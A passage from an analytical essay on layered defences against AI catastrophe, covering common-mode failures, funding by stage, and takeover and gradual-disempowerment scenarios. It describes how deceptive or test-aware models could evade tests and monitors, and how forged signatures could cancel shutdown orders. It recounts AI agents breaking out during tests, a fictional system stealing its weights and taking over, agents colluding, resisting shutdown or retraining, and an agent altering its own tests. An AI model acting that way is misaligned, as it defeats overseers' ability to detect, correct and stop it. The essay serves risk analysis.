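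The grid below covers ten measures on the path of the misaligned system. A dagger (†) marks entries with some published support, which is often theoretical or indirect. The rest are inferences from how the measures work, and someone who knew a particular company's arrangements might fill them in differently.

| Stage | Measure | Deception | Models suspecting a test | One model family | Competitive pressure | Broken cryptography |
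|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Alignment training | defeats† | weakens | weakens† | weakens† | – |
| Prevention | Pre-release testing | defeats | weakens† | weakens† | weakens | – |
| Prevention | Sandboxing | – | – | weakens | weakens | weakens |
| Response | AI monitoring of agents | weakens | weakens | weakens† | weakens | – |
| Response | Shutdown arrangements | weakens | weakens | weakens | weakens | weakens |
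| Response | Emergency cut-off of computing power | weakens | – | weakens | weakens | weakens |
| Response | Software patching | – | – | weakens | weakens | weakens |
| Resilience | Human-held keys for machines | weakens | – | – | weakens | defeats |
| Resilience | Manual operation of infrastructure | – | – | – | weakens | – |
| Resilience | Food reserves | – | – | – | – | – |

A deceptive system can behave well in training and pass its tests, which defeats much of prevention. By inference, deception would also weaken response, because a monitor that reads the system's written reasoning can miss whatever the system leaves out, and people are unlikely to shut down a system that looks harmless. Later, the system might persuade the people who control its access to help it. Sandboxes and patched servers don't rely on the system being honest, so they are the better measures to strengthen if deception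 is the main worry.

**Models suspecting a test.** Developers commonly have one leading model monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a post published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than expected.

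Suspecting a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, and a model that always suspects a test might behave well in real use too. But if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them, good test results stop being evidence for more than one layer. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The audits belong to the prevention stage, while the investigations and much of the monitoring support response. A model that behaves well only in tests, for example by obeying every shutdown order in a drill but resisting the first real one, could lead people to underestimate both c and g.

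A company may use closely related models to write its software, test new systems, watch its agents and help staff during an incident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a similar arrangement, with AI models building, defending and testing the same software, and compares it to Knight and Leveson's experiment under less favourable conditions. The judging experiments support the entries for testing and monitoring.

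The entries for shutdown and cutting off computing power rest on a different inference. Leaders would probably hesitate to switch off a family of models if hospitals, banks and the response team all depended on it, because doing so would hurt everyone at once and take away the responders' own tools. Hugging Face had a milder version of this last problem in July, when commercial models refused to help its investigators.

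**Competitive pressure.** Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. The higher the tax, the stronger the developer's incentive to skip the safety method. In Dung and Mai's grid, the three methods with the lowest tax also share the most failure modes. Competition may therefore push developers towards the combination of methods most likely to fail together.

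The same argument applies to the other organisations in this column. A cloud company that hesitates to disconnect a large customer, a robot maker that leaves out an expensive chip and a power company that lets go of staff who can work without AI all avoid a financial disadvantage against their rivals. Nearly every measure in the grid is exposed to competitive pressure, including every one that could prevent a permanent loss of human influence. Food reserves are an exception if governments pay for them.

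Competitive pressure is also much more common than the 2 per cent cause in the example, but it weakens measures rather than defeating them. Suppose that competition is fierce in half of possible futures, where each layer fails 18 per cent of the time, and mild in the other half, where each fails 2 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time on average, but all three fail together about 0.29 per cent of the time, roughly three times as often as independent layers would. A rare cause that defeats every layer can therefore add more to the risk of joint failure than a common cause that only weakens them.

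The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

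The statement doesn't discuss safety measures, so everything in the column is inferred. Software updates and remote orders generally depend on digital signatures to prove who sent them. If an AI system could forge signatures, it might pass off its own program as a repair or cancel a shutdown order. It could also renew the permissions that keep Gruetzemacher's robots running. Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they have informed knows whether the weaknesses affect signatures.

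An AI system that could break the cryptography behind human-held keys would presumably be very capable in general, and therefore more likely to get past the other measures too. If so, the keys are most likely to fail when people need them most. A manual switch in a power station doesn't have this weakness, as long as somebody can reach it.

None of the five columns contains "defeats" in every row, which is mildly reassuring, but the conditions can occur together. A deceptive system would benefit from recognising tests, and a company under pressure is more likely to save money by using one model family for everything. Estimating each column's probability separately and treating the columns as independent would therefore repeat the mistake of assuming that the layers fail independently.

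### What independence costs

Using models from different companies is the most obvious remedy for the third column, but it only partly works. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined their programs by majority vote. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30 per cent when a single model wrote every version. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt.

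It also costs money and brings new risks. A developer that monitors its agents with a competitor's model has to pay for it and may have to show the competitor confidential work. Running three models takes about three times the computing power of running one. More monitors also raise more false alarms. If three independent monitors each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless actions, and one alarm is enough to stop an agent, staff have to deal with false alarms on nearly 6 per cent of harmless actions. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can also make a system less reliable because it adds components that can break.

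A less accurate model can be the better second monitor if it catches more of what the first one misses. Suppose the first monitor misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions. Model A misses 80, including 60 of those 100. Model B misses 150, including 30 of those 100. Adding A leaves 60 actions undetected, while adding B leaves 30. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research should often favour methods whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other methods over methods that fail less often.

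Finding such a model requires testing, but Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest a way to narrow the choice in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed pairs of answers together. The more patterns two answers share, the smaller the compressed file. They then measured how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce. This excess was 48 per cent lower among the pairs whose writing differed most than among the most similar pairs.

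Comparing the meaning of the answers didn't identify the more independent pairs. But the association is modest (a rank correlation of −0.22), and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group safer. A developer could use their method to pick five candidates and then count the shared misses on its own test cases.

Measures that don't rely on a model avoid the failures in several columns at once. A limit on how much data can leave a building works even if the agent is lying, suspects a test and comes from the same family as its monitor. These measures usually make work slower or less convenient. The data limit can slow legitimate work, and staff who practise running a grid by hand have less time for other tasks.

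The direct remedy for broken cryptography is to replace the vulnerable codes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027. Replacing codes in software is laborious but possible. In Gruetzemacher's robots, the check would be part of the hardware, so people couldn't repair it remotely. Each robot could instead require two signatures based on unrelated mathematical problems, so an attacker would have to solve both. But the robot would also stop if either signature failed to arrive.

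To address models that deceive or suspect they are being tested, developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and monitor how models behave in real use. Both have drawbacks. A realistic test may need real network access, which is how several of the 2026 incidents began, and monitoring real use means reading customers' data. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping alternative training methods in reserve. If systems begin to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a method that makes this less likely. Someone would have to fund that research years before it was needed, and it might never be needed.

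Competitive pressure is the hardest shared cause to remove, because a company that accepts the safety tax alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue expensive methods such as Scientist AI, since they don't face the same commercial pressure. Such a project would need a lot of money, and its system would probably be less capable than commercial rivals for the foreseeable future. The project would reduce the shared cause only if companies adopted its methods or governments required them to.

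## Where the three-stage map misleads

A pandemic fits the three stages well because it starts with a few infections, takes weeks to spread, and leaves survivors who can still influence what happens next. Some AI scenarios unfold differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that several transitions may happen together, that a path may begin at a late stage, and that the irreversible outcome may arrive during the catastrophe rather than after it.

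### Sudden takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known argument that the later stages don't matter. The book is about superintelligence, which they describe as an AI better than every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, sets out the steps of their argument.

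Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program defends its queen. But training it to be nice doesn't determine which goals it ends up with, just as evolution favoured survival and produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence would therefore probably pursue something for which it doesn't need people. It would also win any conflict with them, because it could think far faster, copy itself in minutes and find strategies nobody had anticipated.

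If all this is right, g and e are both close to 1, and p is roughly c. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's online supplement, says that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

Speed alone wouldn't justify ignoring everything except prevention. A large asteroid strike is global at once, so g is near 1, but stored food can still lower e. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that a superintelligence would defeat whatever people had prepared. The catastrophe in their story isn't especially fast. A system called Sable steals its own weights, runs a hidden copy, starts a plague that lasts for years, improves itself, and only then builds the factories with which it takes over the planet.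 On a map, these would be separate transitions. The stages merge because every transition depends on the same condition, that the system outthinks everyone. When the same condition keeps recurring on a map, the later layers may be only one layer, or none.

Kraus thinks the story makes those transitions too easy. Better security might stop Sable from stealing its weights, and cheap language models could search its memories and messages for signs of a plot. Billions of other capable AI agents could also exist by then, and some might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might collude with each other instead.

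The story also starts in a world that has hardly prepared. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, yet its developers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus considers this unrealistic. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous behaviour, and the EU can fine AI providers. The story is therefore a poor guide to how much people will have prepared, though their preparations might still fail against a superintelligence.

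Much of the remaining dispute concerns warning shots, events that reveal a greater danger while doing limited harm. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that developers often retrain and replace their models. A misaligned model might therefore have a reason to attempt a takeover early and clumsily, if it expected to lose its current aims before it was strong enough to succeed. Kraus adds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one too strong to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. But if abilities grow gradually, methods that worked on one generation of models may well help with the next.

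People may also learn the wrong lesson from a warning. In an example from *Will there be warning shots?*, a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon, and AI companies respond by asking to rush ahead with an AI that defends against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, whose authors favour a halt to AI development, therefore examines both whether a warning shot will occur and how likely it is to succeed.

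The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. AI agents did break out visibly and long before they could take over anything, although they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI then extended its monitoring, and two members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill, but the leading companies kept releasing stronger models.

A warning shot can lower c for later systems, but it does not change g for a system that is already too strong to stop. The replies therefore leave the argument about superintelligence largely intact. They better support the claim that weaker systems may cause trouble first, and those systems need a separate map. Suppose that nobody can stop the system in half of all incidents, so g is 1, while g is 0.1 in the other half. A joint map would show a g of 0.55, making the response look mediocre against all incidents when it is good against half of them and useless against the rest.

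### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Both also depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. In the US, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent.

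If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human oversight lose to rivals that don't. Workers stop receiving most of the income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. The economy may meanwhile grow quickly, which makes the change harder to see.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms wear down society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and attacks on household devices, and after automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs.

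The final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario could serve as the onset, but it comes too late to be useful. A cyberattack that is a nuisance today might bring down the weakened society of 2040. Someone who treated the attack as the onset would concentrate on stopping cyberattacks, even though the main change between today and 2040 is that g and e have risen. Estimates of g and e based on today's society would be much too low for 2040.

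Kulveit and colleagues' scenario need not contain a catastrophe. It falls under P(E without C), the earlier term for irreversible outcomes without a catastrophe, and c · g · e leaves that term out. The scenario is also hard to place on the map because it has no clear starting day. Every candidate is a legal, voluntary decision that many organisations made at different times.

Gradual disempowerment also involves no single system to contain. Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental loss of control, which calls for a circuit-breaker, but cutting off the AI wouldn't bring back the staff it had replaced. Chin describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford basic necessities, and concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

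### Thresholds of dependence

When a catastrophe has no onset, someone sorting safety measures can use a threshold instead. One possible threshold is the point at which staff would need longer to restore a service without AI than people could manage without the service.

Suppose restoring a payments company's service by hand takes 1,000 person-days of work, and 100 employees know the procedure. Together they need ten days, and households can manage without payments for 14. If a fifth of those employees leave each year and nobody trains replacements, restoring payments would take 12.5 days after one year and almost 16 after two. During the second year, the restoration time passes 14 days, although nothing has gone wrong on any particular day.

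With thresholds like this, the three stages can still organise the measures. Most of the measures in the table come from Kulveit and colleagues, but the thresholds are only illustrations.

| Stage | Threshold | Measures that act before people cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | One country can't run an essential service without AI | Human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own or decide |
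| Scaling | Most countries can't run most essential services without AI | Taxes on AI revenue that pay for human work in key sectors, agreements between countries |
| Endgame | People can no longer change the arrangement, even over many years | Stronger democratic processes, laws and institutions that people can understand without AI |

Such a map shows where measures are missing and can be used to warn people while they can still turn back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest what to track, including AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complex legislation is. They don't say which levels would be dangerous. Kasirzadeh doesn't either, but suggests basing the thresholds on risk assessments, past trends and a range of experts' views, and updating them regularly.

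The map can't supply meaningful values of c, g and e for this path, because no society has crossed these thresholds and the same weakened institutions would have to act at every stage. It also handles side effects badly. If the government pays people who have lost their jobs to AI, they keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The payments would count as a response on a map of the economy but as a cause on a map of politics. Limits on AI might not last either, because the incentive to get round them grows with the profit they cost.

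Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios are too smooth, because their feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, people react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a major upheaval before the AI arrives. A gradual path would then contain events after all, such as a general strike or a bitterly fought election, which the map-maker could mark as chances to intervene.

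Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect it to weaken as AI helps states predict and suppress unrest. Both sides argue from theory and history, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early years. A strike works because employers need the strikers, and in this scenario that need gradually disappears.

### Accidents in which every part works

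Systems engineers object more generally to drawing an accident as a chain of events. Fault trees and bow-ties trace an accident to parts that fail, so they can miss one in which every part works as intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) rejected these methods for that reason and because a gradual loss of control may have no clear trigger.

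Researchers modelled a typical AI company whose programmers use an AI agent to write code, with monitoring, restricted access and human review already in place. One of their methods, a system-theoretic analysis of controllers and feedback called STPA, revealed problems of timing. For example, the monitor reports after the agent has finished a session, by which time a reviewer may already have approved the code. Harmful code can therefore end up in use even though the monitor and the reviewer have both done their work.

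Another method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. It produced four patterns:

- Several controls weaken together. Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything and face more code than they can review carefully. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.
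- The company installs a new model overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues used a third method and looked for gaps in published safety frameworks. They found someone with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with authority to reduce it. Companies may have someone with authority to reduce use but not say so.

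*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds cases in which people see the danger and don't act. A company may need to switch off an AI system but refuse because its revenue or essential services depend on the system. Governments may relax a safety rule after several years without an accident, even if that was only luck. According to the paper, the cause and the hazard can also occur at the same time, which leaves no chain between them to interrupt.

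A map can show some of this. For example, an analyst can write "the monitor reports too late" beside a transition as a condition for someone to fix. A feedback loop is harder to draw. If an agent keeps changing the tests meant to catch its mistakes, c may rise every month without any single transition being responsible. It is therefore better to do the hazard analysis first and draw the path from its results. Each estimate also needs a date, since a new model can quickly make it obsolete.

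There is still little evidence of how often these patterns occur. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, whereas FRAM calls for observing people at work, and they have not confirmed any of the patterns in practice. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. The 2025 paper analyses only a simple arrangement in which people control a system containing AI, and leaves out interactions between AI agents. Both papers identify possible accidents without estimating their probability. Carlucci and colleagues think nobody can estimate it reliably yet, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

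### When one layer harms another

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out interactions between the layers. The best-documented harmful interaction in AI so far occurred at Hugging Face, where commercial models' refusals, a prevention measure, slowed the investigation of the July intrusion.

Drastic containment could do much greater damage. Suppose that 40 of 100 incidents would become global catastrophes and four of those 40 would be irreversible, so g is 0.4 and e is 0.1. Now suppose that governments shut down power grids worldwide in all 100 cases. Each shutdown is itself a global catastrophe, so g rises to 1. But if only two cases become irreversible, e falls to 0.02. The shutdowns have halved the chance of irreversible harm but caused 60 more global catastrophes. Someone looking only at g would think the response had stopped working. If famine and disorder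 made six cases irreversible instead of two, the shutdowns would have increased both kinds of harm.

Nobody has ever shut down a country's infrastructure to stop an AI system, so the evidence for this damage is indirect. Moersdorf and colleagues' model of farming without industry gives some idea of the scale. Gruetzemacher argues, without measurements, that a poorly prepared society would recover more slowly and be less likely to recover at all.

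Resilience measures can conflict with each other too. In their review, Jehn and colleagues found that many of the features that help a place survive are in tension, and that withstanding a disaster's immediate impact may leave a place less able to cope with the long-term consequences. Their evidence comes from research on disasters such as nuclear war and volcanic eruptions.

Resilience might also make people less careful about prevention. If food reserves make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, as Gruetzemacher hopes, they could also make governments more willing to permit a dangerous system. Direct evidence is lacking, and the nearest comes from safety engineering. According to the 2025 STPA paper, controls often decay because organisations become complacent after a long time without failures. But that complacency comes from a good safety record, which a food reserve doesn't create.

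It is easier to calculate how much carelessness would cancel the benefit. Resilience that halves e lowers p unless c · g at least doubles. If it lowers e only from 0.3 to 0.26, an increase in c · g of about 15 per cent cancels the benefit. A developer racing its rivals probably pays little attention to food reserves, but a minister might cite them as a reason to relax testing rules. Weak measures that get a lot of publicity are therefore the most likely to backfire.

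Some measures help on one path and do harm on another. For example, using AI to run the response may be the only way to keep up with a fast-moving system, but it also makes people more dependent on AI, which is the danger on the gradual path.

### A test of whether the map fits

Before filling in the map for a scenario, the map-maker can ask five questions.

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
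|---|---|
| Does the catastrophe start with an event that people could notice? | Use thresholds of dependence and leave out c, g and e |
| Would responders have time to act after noticing it? | Set g close to 1 and check separately whether resilience would work |
| Do the later transitions depend on different conditions? | Merge the stages that share a condition |
| Does at least one part have to fail? | Analyse the interactions first, then draw the path |
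| Does each measure leave the other layers about as strong as before? | Compare the whole product, p, with and without the measure |

The second answer should come from a drill, and it can change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that technological progress may speed up the response as well as the threat. An automatic cut-off, for example, might change the answer from no to yes.

An engineered pandemic usually passes the first four questions, but travel restrictions are a reason to be careful with the fifth. A misaligned system that is slowly copying itself passes the first three, but it may have escaped without any part failing. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe fails the second and third, and gradual disempowerment fails the first.

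## Finding the neglected stage and choosing where to add effort

Calling a stage neglected may mean that little money goes to it, that few safety measures exist there, or that more effort there would lower the risk a lot. Writers often treat these as the same claim, but any of them can be true without the others. Nobody spends money on stopping gamma-ray bursts, for example, but spending would achieve nothing because nobody knows how to stop one. And a stage that already gets most of the money can still be the best place for the next million if cheap improvements remain. For someone dividing a budget, a stage is neglected if people spend little on it and further effort there would lower the risk more than the same effort elsewhere.

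### Comparing relative reductions

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times we could halve each of c, g and e, rather than how many percentage points we could take off. Halving any one of the three halves the risk, but the value of a fixed cut depends on the other two numbers. With c at 0.5, g at 0.8 and e at 0.1, the risk is 4 per cent, and different cuts have these effects:

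| Change | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| c falls by 0.1, to 0.4 | 3.2 per cent |
| g falls by 0.1, to 0.7 | 3.5 per cent |
| e falls by 0.05, to 0.05 | 2 per cent |

The cut in e is half the size of the cut in c, but it removes two and a half times as much risk.

The rule compares stages on a single path. If the misaligned-system path carries a risk of 4 per cent and the pandemic path 0.2 per cent, halving e on the pandemic path removes 0.1 percentage points, while cutting any factor on the misaligned-system path by a twentieth removes 0.2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between risks, but they note that the formula extends easily to several risks at once. A measure that works on both paths, such as food reserves, then gets credit for both.

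### Cost and diminishing returns

Counting in halvings also lets a donor compare measures by cost. Suppose that cutting c from 0.5 to 0.4 costs $20 million and halving e costs $100 million. The cut in c is worth log₂(0.5 / 0.4), or 0.32 halvings, which is a rate of 1.6 halvings per $100 million, compared with one for resilience. Prevention therefore achieves more per dollar, although this cut removes less risk in total than halving e would.

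A second 20% cut will probably cost more, because developers will have already made the easy improvements. If it costs $40 million, it would achieve only 0.8 halvings per $100 million, so the next funding should go to resilience.

A donor with $20 million should therefore spend all of it on prevention, while one with $120 million can afford both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude more generally that, because returns diminish at every stage, spreading money over all three layers makes sense mainly for large budgets. The claim in their title that all the layers matter applies to humanity's total budget. A small donor can check what others have already funded and give the whole sum to the stage where the next halving is cheapest.

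### When a chance is close to 1

Halving a large probability can be much harder than halving a small one. Cutting g from 0.8 to 0.4 requires responders to stop 60 incidents in 100 instead of 20. Cutting e from 0.1 to 0.05 requires 95 catastrophes in 100 to end in recovery instead of 90. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise against spending on response where g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, as with a large asteroid.

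But g can be close to 1 for two different reasons. With the asteroid, g is high because responders can physically do almost nothing. With a slowly spreading AI system, g might be high only because no cloud company has practised finding and deleting the copies. A few months of preparation could then lower it with less effort than anything else on the map. The map-maker can't tell from g alone whether effort would be wasted, and so has to estimate how much the best available measure would change it.

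Even a small e can be hard to halve if most of the remaining cases involve a system that hunts for survivors.

### Where the grants go

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists 2025 donations totaling roughly $570 million, though some money may appear twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of that. The bulletin doesn't sort grants by stage, so any estimate of the split depends mostly on how one classifies Coefficient Giving's grants. Its public grants database is incomplete and omits, for instance, a $160 million grant the foundation announced in July 2026.

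The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the donor Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025. Roughly $29 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and less than $0.2 million to other global catastrophic risks. If every grant in the last two groups had paid for response or resilience, these would have received about 8 per cent of the money. The true share could be higher, because Tallinn's priorities for AI include off-switches, or lower, because some biosecurity work is prevention.

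UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the UK's Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, charities and companies, and describes three of its projects. They cover rules and incentives for deployed systems, more predictable training, and an AI that explains things without pursuing goals. All three are mainly prevention. But an alignment fund wouldn't be expected to pay for response measures such as food reserves, so the £27 million isn't evidence of what Britain spends on response.

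The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, uses "resilience" as the name of a whole programme. In June 2026, it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under that heading. By 1 November, it had still not published a list of them, as Manifund records. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes four areas of work. (Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme.) In the three-stage scheme, they belong in different places:

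| Area | What the money is for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Keeping expertise, equipment and materials from attackers | Prevention |
| Biology | Early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air | Response |
| Cybersecurity | Protecting organisations that can't afford good defences | Response to a loose AI system, but prevention if the onset is a criminal's first break-in |
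| Model safety | Independent testing, standards and alignment research | Prevention |
| Young people | Research on how AI affects them | Neither path |

No row falls mainly under resilience as the scheme defines it, although protective equipment could also keep essential workers working after a pandemic had become global. Entering the $130 million in the resilience column would be badly wrong, and nobody outside the foundation can divide the sum correctly without a list of grants.

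In September 2026, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access to cybersecurity models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. On the misaligned-system path, better-defended servers are mainly a response measure, so including this one programme makes response look well funded rather than badly underfunded. But subsidised access to a company's own products may cost the company far less than its stated value, so it shouldn't be counted as equivalent to the same amount in grants.

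Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has applied the three layers to AI. Its *Building global resilience to AI risks* concludes that a large share of money and attention goes to prevention. The charity gave the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, $156,770 to study how the US government could detect and contain AI incidents.

Its more recent grants look different. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth over $1 million in total. Three of them, together worth $763,000, fund prevention by paying for tests of AI models or for making test results comparable. The other two go to defending Britain's AI safety institutions and to coordinating about 130 organisations. The charity funded testing because the EU's AI Office was about to gain enforcement powers and lacked the tests it needed.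 Still, a funder that considers resilience neglected spent most of this money elsewhere, which suggests that urgency and the supply of ready projects also affect how money is divided.

### Counting papers, staff and measures

A research review can make a stage look empty because that stage is outside the review's scope. The 2025 review by Arb Research drew on every alignment paper on the main preprint server and organises about 800 links, almost all about prevention or monitoring. Its stated scope excludes misuse, policy and resilience, so the absence of food reserves from the review is not evidence that people neglect them.

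Staff counts have a similar problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Its largest technical categories are miscellaneous research, the safety of language models, and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings). It has no category for response or resilience.

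We can still make a rough estimate from Gruetzemacher's list of the organisations behind recent work on loss-of-control incidents. Four of them appear in the staff tables: Apollo Research, The Future Society, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CARMA. Together with Gruetzemacher's own institute, they have 56 staff, or 5 per cent of the total, and most of those people presumably spend their time on other work. But the tables omit RAND, which published about half of the work on the list.

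The totals are also uncertain. The analysis bases them on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and one commenter calculates from past revisions that it may be missing a third to half of the people. Arb Research counts more than 500 people as working "in some sense" on one family of training methods. That is nearly as many as the other count finds in all of technical AI safety, so the two must define a safety researcher differently.

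Counting measures instead of people is even less informative. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into 23 subcategories. One of the most common, with 125 measures, is "risk management", which includes finding, assessing and dealing with all kinds of risk. Some of those 125 might be tests before release and others emergency plans, so someone would have to reread each one to place it on a three-stage map.

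The contents of such a list also depend on the documents it draws from. *When AI Fails, What Works* (2026) extends the same classification with actions that people took in real AI incidents, because the original drew only on published frameworks. A list drawn from incidents will contain more response measures, since people had to deal with the harm after it happened. Because there has been no global AI catastrophe, the list can't contain measures tested against one.

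Of the 22 measures sorted earlier, 11 are mainly prevention, six are mainly response and four are resilience, with monitoring divided between prevention and response. These counts don't show how much work goes into each stage, because alignment training employs hundreds of people while human-held keys for robots are still a proposal. Headings can also mislead, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists even audits before deployment under resilience.

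These counts all leave out most public spending. Governments pay for hospitals, disease surveillance, emergency services and grain stores whether or not AI is dangerous, and few people would list that money under AI safety. AI companies also pay for much of their own prevention work, which doesn't appear in lists of grants.

### Is work after the onset neglected?

Gruetzemacher's list of related work supports the claim that research on loss of control neglects what happens after the onset. It includes ten works on managing or withstanding such incidents, all from 2025 and 2026, whereas Arb Research's review of a single year includes hundreds of alignment papers. The list isn't exhaustive, but a few missing papers wouldn't close the gap.

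The claim is much weaker for misuse, because public health services have worked on outbreaks for far longer than anyone has worked on AI safety. Their work may be inadequate, but a search for papers about AI would miss nearly all of that work.

Bernardi and colleagues make the narrower claim that efforts to manage the risks of modest AI systems often focus on adaptation, meaning changes to society rather than to the AI. They say most efforts for more advanced systems focus on which abilities developers build and who gets access to them. They give no count of these efforts. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, but give no comparable figure for AI.

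They also draw their dividing line somewhere other than the onset of a catastrophe. Their category of adaptation includes penalties for harmful use, which count as prevention on the pandemic path. So their claim could be true even if plenty of money went to response. It is evidence that people concentrate on changing AI systems, which is different from concentrating on the time before a catastrophe.

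Incident plans are no longer especially scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites several proposals for reporting and responding to incidents, and names gaps in implementation as one of the main challenges. The field seems to lack staff who have practised the plans and have the authority to carry them out. One rehearsal involving the large cloud companies would probably lower g more than another paper proposing an incident plan.

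The hardest claim to support is that more effort would be worthwhile. Founders Pledge gives four reasons to put more effort into resilience. It adds another layer of protection, helps against several threats at once, gets little attention from philanthropists, and is probably easier than prevention, since competition makes prevention harder and crisis managers already know much of what resilience requires. These reasons are sensible, but the charity doesn't estimate how much risk a given sum would remove. It also uses "resilience" for everything between the release of a dangerous system and the point where the system threatens humanity's existence. Of the seven ideas on its list, shutdown mechanisms (first) and containment plans (third) count as response in the three-stage scheme, and only general disaster preparedness is plainly resilience.

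The evidence suggests that people in AI safety spend little on stopping or surviving a misaligned system that has already escaped human control. Few working measures exist for stopping such a system, so the first improvements are likely to be cheap, which makes response to misalignment a good candidate for additional funding. The case for resilience is weaker because the cheapest measures, such as stored food, don't restore human control. We can't extend either conclusion to misuse without counting public spending.

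### The case for putting prevention first

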